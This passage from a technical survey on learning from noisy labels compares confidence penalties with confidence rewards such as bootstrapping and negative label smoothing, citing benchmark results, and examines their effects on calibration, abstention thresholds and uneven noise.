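| Symmetric, 40% | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Symmetric, 60% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Asymmetric, 30% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
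| Asymmetric, 40% | 1.5 | 8.4 |

ProSelfLC beat the confidence penalty in all six tests, and its networks had the lowest entropy on the training set. Wang and colleagues present this as a defence of entropy minimisation. The result shows that low entropy is compatible with high accuracy under noise. It is weaker evidence that rewarding confidence works better than penalising it, because ProSelfLC also varies its strength by example and over time, while the penalty had a fixed strength. Fixed bootstrapping is the fairer comparison. It beat the penalty by 2.2 points at 40% symmetric noise and by 0.7 points at 60%, but lost the other four tests, including a 3.4-point loss at 40% asymmetric noise.

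On Clothing1M, the fixed versions of bootstrapping and the penalty reached 72.3% and 72.4% accuracy, while ProSelfLC reached 73.4%. On ImageNet with its ordinary labels, bootstrapping raised accuracy from 75.5% to 75.8%, but the penalty lowered it.

### Holding predictions to earlier ones

Entropy minimisation depends only on the current prediction, so it starts to support a wrong label as soon as that label takes the lead. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running average of the network's past predictions for each training example. After each new prediction p, they update the average t to μt + (1 − μ)p, where μ is a constant below one. Their loss is

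−log p_y + λ log(1 − Σ p_i t_i)

The extra term falls as the prediction agrees more closely with the average. It also rewards confidence, since the sum is largest when the prediction puts everything on the class that t favours. Its slope for logit i is

λp_i(Σ_k p_k t_k − t_i)/(1 − Σ_k p_k t_k)

Suppose the average for the mislabelled photograph is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), but the current prediction is (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), which favours the wrong label. The logit slopes from cross-entropy are 0.40 for the true class and −0.45 for the wrong label. With λ = 3, the new term adds −1.00 and 0.92 to these slopes, so gradient descent raises the true class's logit and lowers the wrong label's. An entropy reward would favour the wrong label at this point.

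The slope also stays large for confident predictions. When t and p both give one of three classes a probability of 0.99, the slope for that class is −0.49λ, whereas the slope of the entropy is only −0.05. The term can therefore cancel the gradient from a wrong label even when the network gives the true class a probability close to 1. It also keeps the gradient from correctly labelled examples large after the cross-entropy gradient has become small. Liu and colleagues tried penalising the KL divergence from the averages instead, but the network then overfitted the averages.

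They tested the method with a ResNet-34, repeating each run with five draws of the noise. The figures below are for 40% noise.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Bootstrapping | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 81.9% | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 80.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 48.2% | 47.7% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 42.7% | 45.1% | 73.3% |

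The method reached 72.9% on Clothing1M, compared with 69.1% for cross-entropy. Bootstrapping did far worse here than in Wang's experiments, where ε was 0.5. A small weight on the prediction, such as the recommended 0.05, would explain the difference.

The method needs early predictions that are worth preserving. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, it beat generalised cross-entropy by more than six points, but with 80% noise it reached only 29.8% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for generalised cross-entropy.

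### Negative label smoothing

One can also reward confidence without using the network's predictions. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, allow the label smoothing weight α to be negative. With three classes and α = −0.3, the one-hot label (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), so lowering the predicted probabilities of the other two classes reduces the loss.

Their argument is that label noise already smooths the labels. With two classes, flipping each label with probability ρ has the same average effect as label smoothing with a weight of 2ρ. Suppose a smoothing rate of α* works best on clean labels. Smoothing the noisy labels by α gives the same average target if

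(1 − α)(1 − 2ρ) = 1 − α*

Solving for α gives the best rate on noisy labels:

α = (α* − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)

In the paper's notation, this is (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e), where r* is α* and e is the noise rate ρ. The best α is negative when the noise rate exceeds α*/2. If α* is 0.1, the best α turns negative above 5% noise and reaches −0.5 at 20%. For C classes, ρC/(C − 1) replaces 2ρ. With α* = 0, the formula gives backward correction.

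The formula closely predicted the best smoothing rates in a text experiment on AG News, which has four classes of news article. No smoothing was best on clean labels. At 10%, 20% and 40% symmetric noise, the predicted rates of −0.15, −0.36 and −1.14 gave the highest accuracy of all rates tried, and at 30% the predicted rate gave accuracy within 0.05 points of the best. At 40% noise, the predicted rate raised accuracy from 82.4% to 86.4%.

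However, the derivation only matches averages. With a negative rate, the loss on a single example has no lower bound, a weakness shared with backward correction. On a small two-class dataset with 10% noise, Wei, Liu and colleagues measured an average loss of −61,893 at α = −1.5.

In their CIFAR experiments with a ResNet-34, negative smoothing from the start often failed completely. With 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, α = −0.4 gave an accuracy of 19.7%. They therefore trained with plain cross-entropy for 120 epochs, then applied smoothing for another 100 at a learning rate of one millionth. With this warm-up, the same α gave 89.6%. The table shows the best average accuracy for each sign of α from either procedure.

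| Dataset and noise | Best positive α | α = 0 | Best negative α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 93.1% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 30% | 87.9% | 86.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 54.3% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
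| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 41.6% | 38.1% | 46.5% |

Negative smoothing did better at high symmetric noise, as the theory predicts. Positive smoothing did better at 20% asymmetric noise and tied at 20% symmetric noise, though its best single result there was higher, at 90.2% against 89.1%. The comparison somewhat favours negative smoothing, because the table draws on six negative rates but only three positive ones, all at least 0.4.

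The formula does not explain the size of the best negative rates. With α* = 0, it gives −0.8 for CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise, but accuracy was still rising when the rate reached −6, the lowest tried.

Much of the gain over cross-entropy probably comes from the warm-up. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, a warmed-up network reached 54.4% with α = 0.4, 57.0% with α = −0.4 and 58.5% with α = −4. Wei, Liu and colleagues do not report a warmed-up network continued with α = 0, but it would presumably have fallen between the first two figures, six to nine points above the 48.0% for ordinary cross-entropy training. Negative smoothing itself would then account for the remaining 1.5 to 4 points.

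Negative smoothing also does better on human label errors, though mostly by a small margin. Wei, Liu and colleagues found that the best negative smoothing rate beat the best positive one by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points on the three CIFAR-10 label sets of CIFAR-N. The gap was 0.8 points on Clothing1M and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, where negative smoothing reached 58.6% accuracy.

### Gains on both sides of zero

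Lu and colleagues tested both negative and positive coefficients on the entropy term of the confidence penalty, which they call "energy regularized loss". They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% symmetric noise and 20% asymmetric noise, and ran each setting three times. Most negative coefficients clearly beat plain cross-entropy. Lu and colleagues conclude that methods that lower confidence and methods that raise it can both improve accuracy under noise.

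Penalising confidence and rewarding it can both help under symmetric noise, because cross-entropy lies between two extremes that both tolerate label errors. A very strong confidence penalty brings the loss close to least squares, where noise shrinks the logits without reordering them.

Suppose instead that every prediction gives nearly all its probability to one class and the same tiny amount to each of the others. Cross-entropy is then almost zero if the label is the favoured class and a large constant otherwise. Its sum over all possible labels is therefore the same for every such prediction, which is the condition for a symmetric loss. Lu and colleagues prove a similar result for extremely confident models.

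For the unmistakable cat photographs with 40% symmetric noise, a reward of γ = 1 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.60 to 0.93, whereas the penalty lowered it to 0.31. The predicted class is correct with either term, because "cat" still ranks first. As before, this tolerance to noise holds only on average over the noise, and in practice neither term is strong enough to reach its extreme.

### Networks that already know the classes

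The largest reported gains from rewarding confidence are with pretrained networks. Marrium, Mahmood and Bennamoun (2024), in *Implicit to Explicit Entropy Regularization*, froze two Vision Transformers and trained only a small classifier on their outputs. They noticed that entropy fell further during training with noise-tolerant losses than with cross-entropy, so they added λH(p) to each loss. The table shows cross-entropy results for the smaller transformer with a three-layer classifier.

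| Labels | Cross-entropy | With entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 32.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 84.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 59.0% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 48.2% | 73.4% |

A likely reason is that the frozen features already group photographs by class, so the classifier needs only enough correct labels to label each group, and confident predictions keep its boundaries away from the middle of a group. The gains were much smaller on web data with natural label errors, averaging 1.7 points on WebVision, 1.3 on Clothing1M and 0.6 on Food-101N across three standard losses and both transformers.

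The smallest gains in the benchmark deserve little weight. Many of its accuracies, such as 96.48% and 97.26%, are whole multiples of 1/256, and many of the gains are 0.39 or 0.78 points. This suggests that the accuracies were measured on batches of 256 test images, in which case these gains amount to only one or two images. The gains of ten points or more are far too large to discount for this reason. But Marrium and colleagues did not test the confidence penalty, so their results do not show that it would have done worse.

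Rewarding confidence is easier to justify when another part of the model accounts for the noise. Hashmi, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise*, train one network to predict the true class and another to estimate how each annotator confuses the classes. Suppose 60% of the labels for a kind of photograph are "cat" and 40% are "dog". The model could explain these labels with a classifier that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 and annotators who make no mistakes, or with a classifier that is certain of "cat" and annotators who are wrong 40% of the time. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, and a reward for confidence selects the second.

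On CIFAR-10, with 45% of each class relabelled as one other class, their method reached 83.4% with a reward based on the largest probability and 81.2% with one based on entropy. An earlier two-network method with a different regulariser reached 75.9%. Hashmi and colleagues state that their method assumes the true labels are unambiguous. If a photograph could show either of two animals, the method would treat justified disagreement between annotators as labelling error.

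### Labels from a weaker model

In some recent work on language models, the noisy annotator is itself a model. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, used it to label new data, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

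(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 90% with correct labels, a result of 75% recovers half of the gap.

They added a loss that reinforces the strong model's own predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes it as cross-entropy against the weak labels, with weight 1 − ε, plus cross-entropy against the strong model's predicted class, with weight ε. This is hard bootstrapping with ε rising linearly from zero to a chosen maximum. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the two-class version, in which a threshold on the predicted probability determines the predicted class.

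Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example above, accuracy would rise from 67.5% to almost 84%. For smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and on some tasks it did not improve results.

Unlike random noise, a weak model's mistakes are systematic, so the strong model can learn to reproduce them without memorising any single example. Burns and colleagues observed such overfitting within the first pass through the data. Averaging over more examples doesn't remove these mistakes, because closely fitting unlimited weak labels would reproduce the weak model exactly. The strong model's knowledge from pretraining protects it from copying them, and the confidence loss gives that knowledge more weight.

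The paper's other measurements support this account. The confidence loss made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It also reduced the benefit of stopping training at the best moment, as judged with correct labels. When the gap between the models was large, stopping at that moment increased the share recovered by about 15 percentage points under ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

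The confidence loss helped less in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), improving the student only slightly. The paper tested harmlessness with models from the much smaller GPT-2 series. It set the loss's weight at only 0.2 because the loss was unstable with small batches.

### Whether the two sides conflict

Timing only partly reconciles the two approaches. A penalty on confidence that rises gradually and a reward for it that starts after a warm-up both become strong around the end of early learning, when they push the same prediction in opposite directions. Which one helps on a mislabelled example depends on whether the network then ranks the true class or the wrong label highest.

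Rewarding confident predictions would also reinforce the network's mistakes on correctly labelled examples. Whether the reward helps therefore depends on whether the prediction or the label is usually right when they disagree. Results on this differed greatly between two earlier experiments.

In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST run with 40% symmetric noise, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled images after five epochs. If it did equally well on the correctly labelled ones, its prediction was right and the label wrong for 38% of all images, while the reverse was true for only about 2%, so rewarding confident predictions would probably help.

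Lukasik and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise and no label smoothing. Its predictions disagreed with the labels on about 27% of the training images. The label was right in 39% of these disagreements, the prediction in 30%, and neither in the rest. Trusting the network over the labels would have done more harm than good, unless its confident predictions were much more reliable than its others.

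A higher noise rate alone does not determine whether to reward confident predictions, because it makes both the labels and the network's early predictions worse. The formula for negative smoothing accounts only for the labels. Under asymmetric noise, the network's confidence is a poorer guide to the correct class, because its errors tend to fall on the same pairs of classes as the annotators' errors. This may be why fixed bootstrapping gained so little in Wang's asymmetric tests.

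Several of the experiments show that accuracy can fall sharply when training relies on the network's own predictions too soon or too much. Negative smoothing without a warm-up reduced accuracy to 19.7%. *ProSelfLC* also had one severe failure, at 60% symmetric noise with B = 16, the setting where trust in the network's predictions rises most abruptly. Its accuracy there was 32.3%, compared with 47.4% to 47.7% for B from 8 to 14 and 37.9% for plain cross-entropy. The penalty's tests on noisy labels show no comparable collapse at strengths up to β = 1.

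The best argument for penalising confidence is that it doesn't require the network to be right, and it keeps predictions moderate enough for later training to correct them. But it cannot recover a true class that the label contradicts, which is the best argument for rewarding confidence instead. When a network has good features or a strong head start, its predictions contain information that the labels lack, and flattening the predictions wastes that information.

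A single method can penalise confident predictions at first and reward them later. DivideMix applies the penalty during its warm-up. Once it has some evidence about which labels may be wrong, it replaces those labels with sharpened versions of the networks' own predictions, which lowers entropy.

To choose between penalising and rewarding confident predictions, one can train briefly with plain cross-entropy, then draw 200 training examples for which the network confidently contradicts the label and inspect them by hand. The estimated share of correct predictions has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. If the predictions are right much more often than the labels, a gradually increasing reward for confidence is worth testing. If the labels are right at least as often, a reward would mostly reinforce errors, and the penalty or plain cross-entropy with early stopping is safer.

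## Costs: underfitting, distorted confidence and uneven noise

Even when the labels are more reliable than the network's predictions, the confidence penalty has drawbacks. It limits how closely the network fits correct labels as well as wrong ones, and it changes what a confidence score means. It also does not correct label errors that consistently favour one class.

### Underfitting

This example uses ten classes, β = 1 and a correctly labelled photograph whose other nine classes are equally likely. When the label has a probability of 0.2, the upward push on its logit is 84% of what cross-entropy alone would give. This share falls to 60% at 0.3, 28% at 0.4 and zero at 0.48.

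When the penalty stops the network from learning more from a photograph whose label already ranks first, the prediction still matches the label, but the network may miss something useful for other photographs. Suppose most photographs of horses show grass, and the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.48 on them by recognising the grass. With the penalty, these photographs then stop contributing to the gradient. Under cross-entropy, the loss would still have a slope of 0.52 on them, and further training might teach the network the shape of the animal as well. The penalised network would then be more likely to misclassify a horse on sand. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the penalty should reduce accuracy on unusual examples first.

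Weak regularisation does little harm to accuracy. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 on ordinary labels, and accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 66.5% on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts in 20 topics, and rose from 93.2% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. At higher β, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

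Underfitting can be much worse with focal loss, a related loss that multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ and so shrinks the contribution of examples that the network already fits. Focal loss is never smaller than cross-entropy minus γ times the entropy, so minimising it also tends to raise entropy. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) chose the γ that gave the lowest calibration error on each dataset. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups. Focal loss is not the confidence penalty, so these figures can't be used to predict the exact effect of any β, but they show that a strength chosen to minimise calibration error can be far too high for accuracy.

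The remedies are a smaller β, a later start or an entropy threshold. The right one depends on where the errors are, so it helps to compare each class's accuracy with its accuracy in a run at β = 0.

### Rare classes

The penalty both helps and harms a class with few examples. Suppose a network cannot yet tell two classes apart, and 90% of the labels name the common one. Under cross-entropy, the common class leads by 2.2 in logits for every input. With β = 1 it leads by only 0.9, so an image of the rare class needs a smaller change in logits to be classified correctly. The harm is the same as for the horses. A rare class has few photographs from which the network can learn a second cue, and the penalty makes each of them stop contributing to the gradient sooner.

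It is not yet known which effect is larger. The CIFAR experiments with noisy labels used the same number of images for every class, and the published figures for Clothing1M are overall accuracies, which a rare class barely affects.

Label noise harms rare classes much more than common ones, with or without the penalty. Suppose nine classes have 1,000 images each and a tenth has 100, with 40% symmetric noise. The tenth class keeps 60 correct labels and receives about 400 wrong ones from the other classes, so only 13% of the images that carry its label belong to it, compared with 62% for each common class. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes the same problem, in which noisy labels from frequent classes overwhelm the clean examples of a rare one. According to Penso, the training methods proposed for this situation all select confident examples, and there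 seem to be no methods for estimating a noise transition matrix from imbalanced data. The penalty makes confident examples scarcer, so it combines poorly with such training methods.

Because the classes are imbalanced, someone can check all 460 images labelled as the rare class by hand in an afternoon. This removes nearly all of the wrong labels that matter for that class. The check misses the 40 members of the class that carry other labels, but losing them does much less harm.

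### What a confidence score means after noisy training

Label noise distorts confidence even when it leaves every prediction correct. For the unmistakable cat photographs with 40% symmetric noise and unlimited data, cross-entropy alone gave "cat" a probability of 0.60, and adding the penalty with β = 1 reduced it to 0.31. If all ten classes are equally clear, both networks are always right, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) against the true labels are 0.40 and 0.69. On held-out images with equally noisy labels, the first network would look perfectly calibrated and the second would have an ECE of 0.29.

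In practice, a network that has memorised wrong labels is often too confident, and moderate regularisation can then bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues measured this for label smoothing with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. Expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, from 0.111 without smoothing to 0.108 at α = 0.1, but rose to 0.156 at α = 0.2. Accuracy kept improving at values of α far above the noise rate, so the best setting for accuracy gave poor calibration. Backward correction was worse still, with an ECE of 0.214 at α = 0.1 and 0.266 at α = 0.2. It raised the network's confidence, whereas smoothing lowered it, so it probably made the network overconfident rather than underconfident.

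Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues measured calibration for the confidence penalty itself, but only on ordinary labels and at β = 0.1. They compared it with label smoothing at α = 0.05.

| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, confidence penalty | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
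| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.022 |
| Bird species, ResNet-101 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.081 |

The penalty helped in four of the six rows and helped less than smoothing in all of them. The settings explain the last row. With 20 classes, β = 0.1 lets a free prediction reach 0.999, whereas smoothing at α = 0.05 stops it at 0.95, so the penalty was close to inactive. The table therefore covers only a weak setting and does not show how β = 1 affects calibration under heavy noise, where the calculation above predicts severe underconfidence.

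The penalty also distorts confidence on images that have no single correct label. Suppose 70% of annotators call a blurred animal a dog and 30% call it a cat. Cross-entropy alone, with unlimited labels, would reproduce those shares. With the penalty, ten classes and β = 1, the prediction is 0.36 for "dog", 0.21 for "cat" and about 0.05 for each of the other eight. Classes that nobody chose receive 42% of the probability, so the added entropy does not reflect the annotators' disagreement. Predictions can be checked against such shares using *CIFAR-10H*, which has an average of 51 human annotations per CIFAR-10 test image. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it to examine whether a correction fitted to one-hot labels still works when the target is the full distribution of human answers.

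### Repairing the scores afterwards

Temperature scaling can adjust the scores after training without reducing accuracy. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which softens the predictions when T is above one and sharpens them when T is below one. T is usually chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images.

Temperature scaling needs correct held-out labels. Suppose a ten-class network is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated. With 40% symmetric noise in the held-out labels, its predictions match only 57% of them. Temperature scaling minimises cross-entropy on these labels, so it lowers the confidence to 0.57 and raises the true ECE from zero to 0.38. In Penso's experiments on medical images, scaling with noisy labels could also leave a network worse calibrated than before.

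Penso proposes a correction for cases where the noise rate is known. The method sorts predictions by confidence into bins of equal size and measures the accuracy Ã of each bin on the noisy labels. For symmetric noise, rearranging the earlier formula for noisy-label accuracy gives the bin's true accuracy, A = (Ã − ρ/(C − 1))/a, where a is again 1 − ρC/(C − 1). In the example, Ã = 0.572 gives A = 0.95. The method then chooses the T that brings the mean confidence of the bins closest to their corrected accuracies. This requires only an estimate of how many labels are wrong in each bin, which is much easier than identifying the wrong labels. Penso reports results comparable to those from a clean validation set.

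The correction is sensitive to the assumed noise rate. Assuming that ρ is 0.3 when it is really 0.4 gives 0.81 instead of 0.95. The correction also multiplies sampling error by 1.8 when ρ is 0.4, so the corrected estimate for a bin of 100 images has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

A few hundred relabelled images are often the simpler solution, since temperature scaling has only one number to estimate. Wang, Feng and Zhang found that small validation sets were enough to reach a low ECE. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses calibrated scores to find wrong labels in the training set, and reports that most of the benefit came from the first 100 clean examples. Calibrating on noisy labels worked about as well as no calibration. This result is less negative than Penso's, but detecting mislabelled examples depends less on the exact level of confidence.

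A single temperature cannot fully undo the penalty, even with perfect labels. Suppose 60% of the labels are right for one group of images and 90% for another, with the errors spread evenly over ten classes. At β = 1, the penalised confidences are 0.31 and 0.43. A temperature of 0.53 restores the first to 0.60, its value under cross-entropy, but raises the second to only 0.81 instead of 0.90, because the penalty compressed the high confidences more than the low ones.

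Wang, Feng and Zhang found a similar pattern in experiments with other regularisers on clean labels. The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

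Cross-entropy was much worse calibrated than the regularisers before scaling, but equally well or better calibrated after it. The results before scaling make the regularisers look better than they should, because the experimenters chose the regularisers' strengths by ECE on the test data. The experimenters explain the change using the largest logit of each training image. Under cross-entropy, these values differed visibly between images the network learned early and those it learned late. Under label smoothing, the values bunched together, so the network no longer distinguished easy images from hard ones, and rescaling cannot restore that distinction.

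This is a reason to regularise lightly and rescale afterwards for anyone who has clean held-out labels and needs good probabilities. These experiments included neither the entropy term nor noisy labels, so it is less certain that the advice holds for noisy training sets. A network that has memorised wrong labels can be confidently wrong in ways that rescaling does not correct, and the penalty may be worth using despite its drawbacks if it prevents some of that.

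Later corrections are more selective. Tao, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, observe that Pereyra and colleagues' penalty applies to all examples, although the damage comes from confident errors. They cap the values that enter a trained network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, among predictions with confidence above 0.95, this raised the average entropy of wrong predictions from 0.08 to 0.57 and of right ones from 0.003 to 0.15. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, clipping reduced ECE from 0.175 to 0.040, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.057. They also choose the cap using a held-out set, so noisy labels there would cause the same problem.

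### Similarity between classes

The small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong classes can show which classes resemble each other. Distillation uses this by training one network, the student, on the probabilities assigned by another, the teacher. Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton found in 2019 that label smoothing made teachers more accurate but their students less accurate. They concluded that smoothing had erased the relative differences between the wrong classes, which is plausible because its target gives all of them the same probability.

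Lukasik and colleagues found the opposite when 20% of the labels were wrong. They smoothed the teacher's labels with α = 0.1 and trained a student of the same size.

| Dataset and network | Student of an ordinary teacher | Student of a smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 78.0% | 87.1% |

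The two results fit together if a teacher trained on noisy labels passes on its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Smoothing removes some of both, which helps overall when there is enough noise. The size of the gain on CIFAR-10 is doubtful because the accuracies listed for ordinary distillation, 80.44% and 77.98%, are identical to the paper's accuracies for training without distillation. The baseline may therefore not be ordinary distillation. The gains of 0.5 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 are more reliable evidence, but a teacher trained with forward correction did better on that dataset, at 66.7% and 66.4%.

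Neither study tested the confidence penalty. When the prediction for a single example can be optimised freely, the penalty also gives all the wrong classes equal probabilities, so it could erase the same information. But it barely pushes on very unlikely classes, whereas smoothing pushes hardest on those, so differences among unlikely classes might survive longer under the penalty. Comparing students whose teachers were trained with each method would settle this.

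### Deciding when to abstain

Many systems use confidence to decide which cases to hand to a person. The simplest rule is to accept a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and refer it otherwise. For this rule, the order of the confidences matters more than their level, because if correct predictions rank above wrong ones, some threshold will separate them.

A fixed confidence threshold from an earlier model will fail under a strong penalty because the penalty lowers confidence. With ten classes and β = 1, confidence on fitted examples settles near 0.48, so a rule that refers every case below 0.9 would refer nearly all of them. A new threshold fixes this, provided the penalty hasn't changed how the cases rank by confidence.

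Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing worsens the ranking of predictions by confidence. They trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes. The table shows the number of errors among each network's 9,088 most confident predictions, a tenth of the total.

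| Smoothing α | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Label smoothing made networks' confidence less useful for deciding which predictions to accept, even where it improved overall accuracy. On ImageNet, a user who tolerated at most 1% errors could accept almost none of the smoothed networks' predictions. Smaller experiments on text and tabular data suggested the same problem.

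The proposed explanation compares the gradients of the two losses. Smoothing changes the slope for the largest logit by α − α/C when the prediction matches the label and by −α/C when it does not, so it holds back predictions that match the label more than those that don't. But this difference disappears when the loss is rescaled as cross-entropy plus a multiple of KL(u‖p), because the added slope is then the same in both cases. The measurements are convincing, but the explanation is less so because it depends on how the loss is scaled.

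The same ambiguity arises when this argument is extended to the confidence penalty. In the penalty's usual form, the gradient of the entropy term does not depend on the label, which would suggest no harm. If the same loss is written as a mixture with weights 1 − ε and ε, it would seem to lower confidence in correct predictions. Xia and colleagues tested only smoothing, so the effect of the entropy term on abstention is unknown, and anyone who plans to use a threshold would need to measure it.

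Logit normalisation, a remedy for networks trained with label smoothing, may be worth trying here too. It subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by their p-norm, (Σ|z_i|^p)^(1/p), and uses the largest result in place of the confidence. The value of p is chosen on validation images. The method recovered most of what smoothing had lost and made little difference to networks trained with cross-entropy. Temperature scaling would not do the same, because it leaves the order of confidences largely unchanged.

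### Noise that favours one class

Unlike symmetric noise, asymmetric noise can change which label is most frequent for ambiguous images. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but always label dogs correctly. Among photographs that have a 70% chance of showing a cat, 42% will be labelled "cat" and 58% "dog". With enough data, cross-entropy predicts "dog", and so does the penalised loss at every β, because the penalty never changes which class ranks highest. An image needs a cat probability above 0.83, instead of 0.5, for the network to predict "cat".

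The penalty can correct a boundary that a simple model has misplaced, as with the two clouds of points where only one had wrong labels, but it can't correct misleading label frequencies. Forward correction can correct them in the cat and dog example if the noise transition matrix is accurate, because it accounts for a "dog" label being only weak evidence against a cat.

The correct class still ranks first for clear images, but the confidence becomes uneven. With the same noise and only these two classes, cross-entropy gives clear dogs a confidence of 1.00 and clear cats 0.60. With β = 1, the values are 0.78 and 0.55. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would accept every clear dog and refer every clear cat, although all the predictions are right. Wei, Liu and colleagues derive this pattern for label smoothing with two classes. When the noise rates differ, no smoothing rate, positive or negative,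 removes all the bias. The remaining bias makes the network overconfident in the class with cleaner labels and underconfident in the other. A single temperature cannot remove all the bias either.

Instance-dependent noise is worse, because it can make the wrong label the most common one even for images that an expert would find easy. Suppose a fifth of all cat photographs are blurred, and annotators label 70% of these as dogs, but only 7.5% of the sharp ones. Only 20% of all the cats are mislabelled, but most of the blurred ones are. For the blurred cats, cross-entropy gives "dog" a probability of 0.70 and "cat" 0.30. The penalty at β = 1 lowers these to 0.36 and 0.21, as for the ambiguous animal earlier, so "dog" still ranks first. More data with the same noise would only make the classifier more certain to learn this error.

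Knowing the correct average noise rate does not help either. Correcting the blurred cats' label frequencies with the 20% figure still favours "dog", at 0.625 against 0.375 for "cat". Penso's method for calibration with a general noise matrix fails for a similar reason. It assumes that, given the true class, the wrong labels are unrelated to the network's predictions. Here the network and the annotators mislabel the same photographs in the same way, so the network's errors look like correct predictions.

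Human label noise seems to be somewhat uneven too. The aggregate labels in CIFAR-N are the majority vote of three annotators. If each annotator had independently mislabelled 17.2% of the images, at most 8% of images would have had two or more wrong labels. The aggregate set is wrong for 9.0%, so the errors must cluster on particular images or classes. Simulated instance-dependent noise is also clustered, but usually on images that networks find hard, which may differ from those people find hard. A method that handles simulated noise well could therefore do better or worse on human labels.

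The penalty's gains on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise came from an easier setting. At most 40% of the images in any class were mislabelled, and the errors did not depend on the image, so the true class remained the most likely label for clear images.

Collecting more labels of the same quality can increase label errors on some images. If three annotators vote on each cat, the share of sharp cats with a wrong label falls from 7.5% to 1.6%, but the share for blurred cats rises from 70% to 78%. The votes can still help identify images to relabel, because the annotators disagree on 63% of the blurred cats and only 21% of the sharp ones. Having an expert relabel the disputed images, or relabelling them from the original high-resolution files, focuses effort on the images where the majority is most likely to be wrong.
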